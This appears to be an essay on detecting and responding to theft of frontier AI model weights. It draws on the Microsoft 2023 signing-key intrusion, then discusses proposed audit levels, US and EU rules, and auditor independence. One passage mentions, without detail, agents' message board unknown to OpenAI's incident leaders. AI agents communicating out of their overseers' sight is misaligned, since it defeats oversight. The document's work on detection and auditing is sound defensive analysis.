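The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, brought together experts from government and industry to study major cyber incidents, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. For its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), it spent about seven months interviewing 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its competitors and some of the victims. Microsoft cooperated fully and also answered questions in writing. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

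The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intruders before Microsoft did. On June 15, 2023, its security staff saw unusual access to its email, and on June 16 an alert rule they had written went off several times. The rule used a log of which applications had opened which mailboxes. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

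The earliest known access to the mailboxes was on May 15, so detection took at least 31 days. It may have taken longer, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

Microsoft was also slow to understand what State had found. Like OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, its responders first assumed a more ordinary cause than the real one, in this case that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. Microsoft did not realise until June 26 that the intruders were signing tokens with its own key, and it gave the incident its highest urgency rating on June 27, eleven days after State's report. The board says the key was cancelled on June 24, two days before Microsoft apparently understood the problem, so the containment time is uncertain by a few days.

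### The missing logs

Missing logs made it hard for victims to work out what they had lost. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for them after the discovery, but it could not supply records it had never collected. It first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but later logs showed access on June 6. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering victims' devices because Microsoft had initially, and wrongly, suggested that the intruders were stealing tokens from those devices.

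Microsoft's own records had a more serious gap, with no logs showing how or when the key was stolen. Microsoft therefore drew up 46 hypotheses, including ones involving an insider and a quantum computer. For each, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen again in the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the key had been stolen. Any company whose model weights are stolen would do well to investigate the same three points.

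Microsoft suspects that the theft was connected to an intrusion by the same group between April and August 2021, through the account of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, but it has no direct evidence of this. If the group did take the key then, the theft went unnoticed for roughly two years. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, so it should have been useless by 2023. But Microsoft delayed that step, then stopped replacing such keys altogether after the manual process caused a large outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

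An alarm for large transfers might catch someone copying a frontier model's weights, but it would not have caught the theft of Microsoft's signing key, because a key is tiny. Microsoft had a second chance to discover the theft because the thieves had to use the key on its systems, where the forged tokens left traces. Someone with stolen weights can run the model on private computers without leaving anything in the developer's logs, so a developer that misses the copying may not get another chance to discover it.

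### What the board could and could not learn

The board's access mattered most in exposing an error in Microsoft's public account. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the announcement until March 12, 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice.

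For six months, Microsoft's customers had reason to believe that the company had found and closed the gap. Reading the post more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. Readers of OpenAI's report on the July 2026 intrusion also cannot check most of its account of the response. The Microsoft case shows that a company's detailed report on its own incident can be wrong about the main point, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI made a similar mistake.

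The board's evidence was also limited. It criticised Microsoft partly because other cloud companies protected their keys better, but its footnotes on those protections mostly cite meetings with those companies, so it relied largely on Microsoft's competitors to describe their own security. Even with full access, the board could not have examined logs that Microsoft never had.

Several of the board's recommendations to cloud companies would suit AI developers and their hosts:

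- log all access to the systems that hold keys, check those logs continuously, and keep them for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires
- give customers logs of all access to their business data, including access by the cloud company's own staff, and keep them for at least six months at no extra charge
- report suspected state-sponsored intrusions to the US government even when no law requires it
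- tell customers what the company does not yet know, and promptly correct mistakes

If the first recommendation were applied to model weights, a developer that used a model for 18 months would keep the access logs for three and a half years. The second would help a developer that suspects a technician at a neocloud. The board also wanted CISA to check every year which protections the major cloud companies serving the government had adopted, and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

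The board could not make anyone follow its recommendations. One of its members, Robert Joyce, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). He was well placed to form an impression, but he posted this within weeks of the report, too soon to show whether the recommendations had worked.

### The end of the board's membership

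On January 20, 2025, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended all current memberships of its advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that this removed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members from outside government. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board's future role was in question.

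The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that hacked nine US telecommunications companies. A dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). In the same article, Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to have to start again with only interview notes to help them.

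A standing board has an advantage over investigators whom a company invites in after a breach. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after the July 2026 intrusion, whereas the review board that investigated Microsoft had seven months, could interview victims and competitors, and kept asking questions when Microsoft's answer was unsatisfactory. But the board also depended on Microsoft's cooperation, which a company with more to hide might have refused. A future board for AI incidents would be more useful if it could demand documents.

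### Audits before an incident

An inquiry can begin only after someone has noticed a breach, but an audit can look for the same gaps beforehand. In 2022, for example, an auditor could have asked Microsoft for a list of everyone who had accessed its signing keys and found that the logs were inadequate while there was still time to fix them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of frontier developers. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to check companies' claims about safety and security and to compare their practices with relevant standards. Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organisations could gain work from the proposal.

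The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, auditors get more access and time, and rely less on what the company says. The last column of the table applies the levels to incident response, which Brundage and colleagues treat as part of a company's governance.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it could establish about incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
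| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Whether the plan exists and names people who can order a shutdown |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, escalation logs and information on past incidents; interviews across departments | Whether staff followed the plan in the incidents the auditor examined |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | How staff handle alerts as they happen; whether the company's records are complete enough to investigate a theft |
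| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Whether the company is hiding incidents or falsifying its records |

Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that AAL-1 audits were already possible and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were uncertain about both.

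Even an AAL-1 audit would reveal some problems, such as a plan that gives nobody authority at night. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor at this level cannot detect gaps between what a company has written and what it does. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI in June 2026 might well have approved a sensible response plan. An AAL-2 auditor with the escalation logs could have asked why the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard about the agents' message board. But the auditor would have had to choose the right logs, since AAL-2 audits assume that the auditor's samples are representative.

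A level describes how confident an auditor is in their conclusions, not how good the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's incident response is terrible, so readers need the conclusions as well as the level.

They also need to know what the auditor found first. Brundage and colleagues expect companies will often be able to fix problems before the results come out. This helps security, but a report published after the fixes may make the company look better prepared than it was. For incident response, the auditor should publish both the share of test thefts that staff stopped on the first attempt and the share they stopped after the company made changes.

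None of the four descriptions includes a timed test of whether staff notice someone copying weights. This is surprising, because such a test needs much less access than an AAL-3 audit. An AAL-2 auditor could arrange for someone to copy a dummy checkpoint and record the response, as the financial regulators' testers do with flags in banks' systems. This would be more useful evidence of readiness than several more weeks of interviews.

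### Looking at the whole company

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and two of their examples are particularly relevant to weight theft. In the first, an auditor checks a developer's main public model but misses a riskier internal one. OpenAI's staff made much the same mistake in July when they overlooked a running checkpoint. In the second, a company protects its public service well but leaves its training systems or weight storage exposed.

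To rule out these errors, an auditor has to know about every copy of the weights, including those at neoclouds, and it is difficult to prove that none is missing. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could carry weights out of a data center on a USB stick, leaving little evidence. To find what a company has omitted, they suggest tracking all its computing power and paying rewards to whistleblowers. Tracking computing power might expose a secret training run, but copying a file uses so little that whistleblowers would probably be more useful for detecting a theft.

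Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues list incident response among the slower-changing parts of a company, which an auditor might assess once or twice a year, with extra reviews after serious incidents. That schedule seems right for checking who has the authority to order a shutdown, but it is too slow for monitoring software and on-call staff, which can change in a week. They also suggest that a certificate should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. For incident response, the triggers could include a move to a new neocloud, the loss of several on-call staff, or the failure of a log that the auditor relied on.

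### What the law requires

An EU code and three US state laws matter most here. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

| Law or code | Main duties relevant to weight theft | Does it test ability? |
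|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Name the kinds of attackers that security should stop; protect the weights; test defences; report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days | Partly. It calls for red-teaming, but sets no maximum time for detecting or stopping a theft |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the response to critical safety incidents; report those incidents within 15 days | No. It demands a document and reports |
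| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No. It also demands a document and reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Only if the auditor tests the response instead of checking documents |

The EU code comes closest to testing a company's ability to respond to incidents. Its security measures include red-teaming and staff who monitor alerts and deal with breaches promptly, though a company may use other measures that achieve the same aims. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code also requires independent evaluations of models, at least if the company can find qualified evaluators. Those evaluations mainly cover what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so a company could pass them without anyone checking whether it would notice a theft. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed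 the code by January 2026.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects its weights, and the company can be fined for breaking its own promises. But the law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model to study it would probably cause neither, so the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to report what could be its most serious theft ever. The EU code is much better here because it covers the theft itself.

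The reporting deadlines differ, but each is counted from when the company learns of the incident. Google took 587 days to discover Linwei Ding's first upload. A developer that took as long to discover stolen weights and reported the theft the next day would still meet a 72-hour deadline. Slow detection may breach the company's own framework, but only if that framework includes a time limit for detecting thefts.

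The Illinois audits could fill some of this gap, depending on what auditors check. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require companies to have safety and security policies but set few standards for their content. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy can therefore approve a weak one. To measure readiness, Illinois could require auditors to report how many unannounced test copies they made and how many the company stopped in time.

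### Information requests and the White House accord

The European Commission requested information about security practices in August 2026, the month it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so the answers should be more reliable than unsupported public statements, though they are still the company's own account. The Commission will learn most if it asks for facts it can later check, such as response times in recent incidents. If the answers remain confidential, they may help the Commission enforce the law, but customers and the public may learn little about readiness.

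The US government has relied more on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2, 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models and invited developers of models with advanced cyber abilities to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order also directs agencies to develop a classified process for identifying such models. The government may learn from this which models a thief would most want, but testing a model's hacking skills does not show whether its developer could protect it.

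On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Its effect depends on who chooses the auditors, what they may see and whether anyone publishes the results. A company could satisfy such a loose promise with a short review of its documents.

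Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. By late November, Clayton was also filling in as national cyber director, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). A White House spokeswoman cited the force as part of the administration's work on cybersecurity. None of this shows that any of the six companies has appointed an auditor, or that an auditor has tested its response to a theft.

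Hiring at CISA could eventually matter more. Townhall also reported that the agency was lifting limits on hiring and planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others. The new staff will have plenty of other work, but a larger CISA would be better able to carry out the yearly checks of cloud companies that the review board recommended, and could extend them to neoclouds that hold model weights.

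### Too few auditors

A common worry about mandatory audits is that too few people can do them well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. If the law requires more audits than these organisations can do, auditors may rush, or companies may hire auditors who know little about AI.

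The shortage is less serious for incident response than for, say, judging whether a model is deceiving its testers. Many companies already imitate attackers and test networks, and they are familiar with much of the equipment in a training cluster. They would need AI specialists to explain what normal traffic looks like and which files hold the weights, but each audit might need only a few specialists.

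Suppose auditors run one short test a week at each of six developers, and each test takes two working days to prepare, carry out and write up. That makes

6 × 52 × 2 = 624 working days a year,

or about three full-time people. The long campaigns that look for unknown routes would take far more work, and three people could not cover every system or country. Still, a shortage of experts on AI behaviour is a poor reason to postpone tests of whether anyone notices a stolen file.

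The lack of agreed standards may be a harder shortage to fix. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI audits have no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. Without them, one auditor might fail a company for taking an hour to stop a theft, while another might praise the same company for having a plan. Illinois has until 2028 to prevent such inconsistency, and a few early audits that publish their methods would help.

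### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Auditors who depend on a developer for future work have a reason to go easy on it, even if their fee for the current audit does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues compare the risk to the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They want other ways to pay auditors but do not recommend a particular one because there is little evidence about which works.

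One ordinary safeguard would be hard to apply. In other fields, a client may threaten an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If six frontier developers paid one firm equally and it had no other clients, each would provide

100% ÷ 6 ≈ 17%

of its fees. The firm would exceed both limits even with every developer as a client, and most firms would have fewer. A large security company with thousands of other customers could stay below the limit, but it might also sell software to the developers or use their models, as CrowdStrike does.

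Insurers could pay for audits instead. They have a reason to want honest findings because they would lose money if an auditor missed a serious weakness. But insurers care mainly about the losses they cover. A stolen model could cause great harm to people who have no policy and no contract with the developer, and some insurers are already trying to exclude AI risks. A better option is to charge all frontier developers and put the money in a fund controlled by a regulator. The regulator could choose the auditor, and no developer could punish an unfavourable report by withholding the next fee.

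Changing who pays auditors would still leave some conflicts of interest. Many AI experts own shares in AI companies, hope to work for them or need their permission to study unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between auditors and developers should have to wait before doing certain work. They also propose an official body to inspect the auditors. That body could ask a second team to repeat part of an audit with the same access. Timed tests would suit this particularly well, because the second team could copy another dummy checkpoint and see whether it got a similar result.

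Audits paid for by developers can still be useful. Banks usually choose their own testers too, but a regulator can reject the choice and sees the results. If a developer must pay its auditor for now, giving an outside authority the same powers would be a reasonable start.

### Audit reports as targets

A thief could use a good audit report, like a red-team report, to decide where to begin. The report could be stolen from the auditor's computers as well as the developer's, and an auditor with several clients could hold such reports about most of the industry. If auditors also have direct access to models, as they would at AAL-3, a thief might try to use their accounts to steal the weights.

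Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could read sensitive documents at the company's offices, use devices that the company monitors, and divide the most sensitive information among themselves. The company's board and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. These precautions are sensible, but two of them have drawbacks. If the company monitors the auditors' devices, it may find out about a surprise test. Dividing information also makes it harder to find gaps between systems, which is the main reason to audit the whole company. A lead auditor still needs enough information to notice, for instance, that the developer and the neocloud each believe the other is watching a server.

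The danger is greatest for audits that collect a lot of information about defences, and it should affect how much auditors write down. When they test incident response, auditors can leave the routes and technical details with the company and keep only the times and results.
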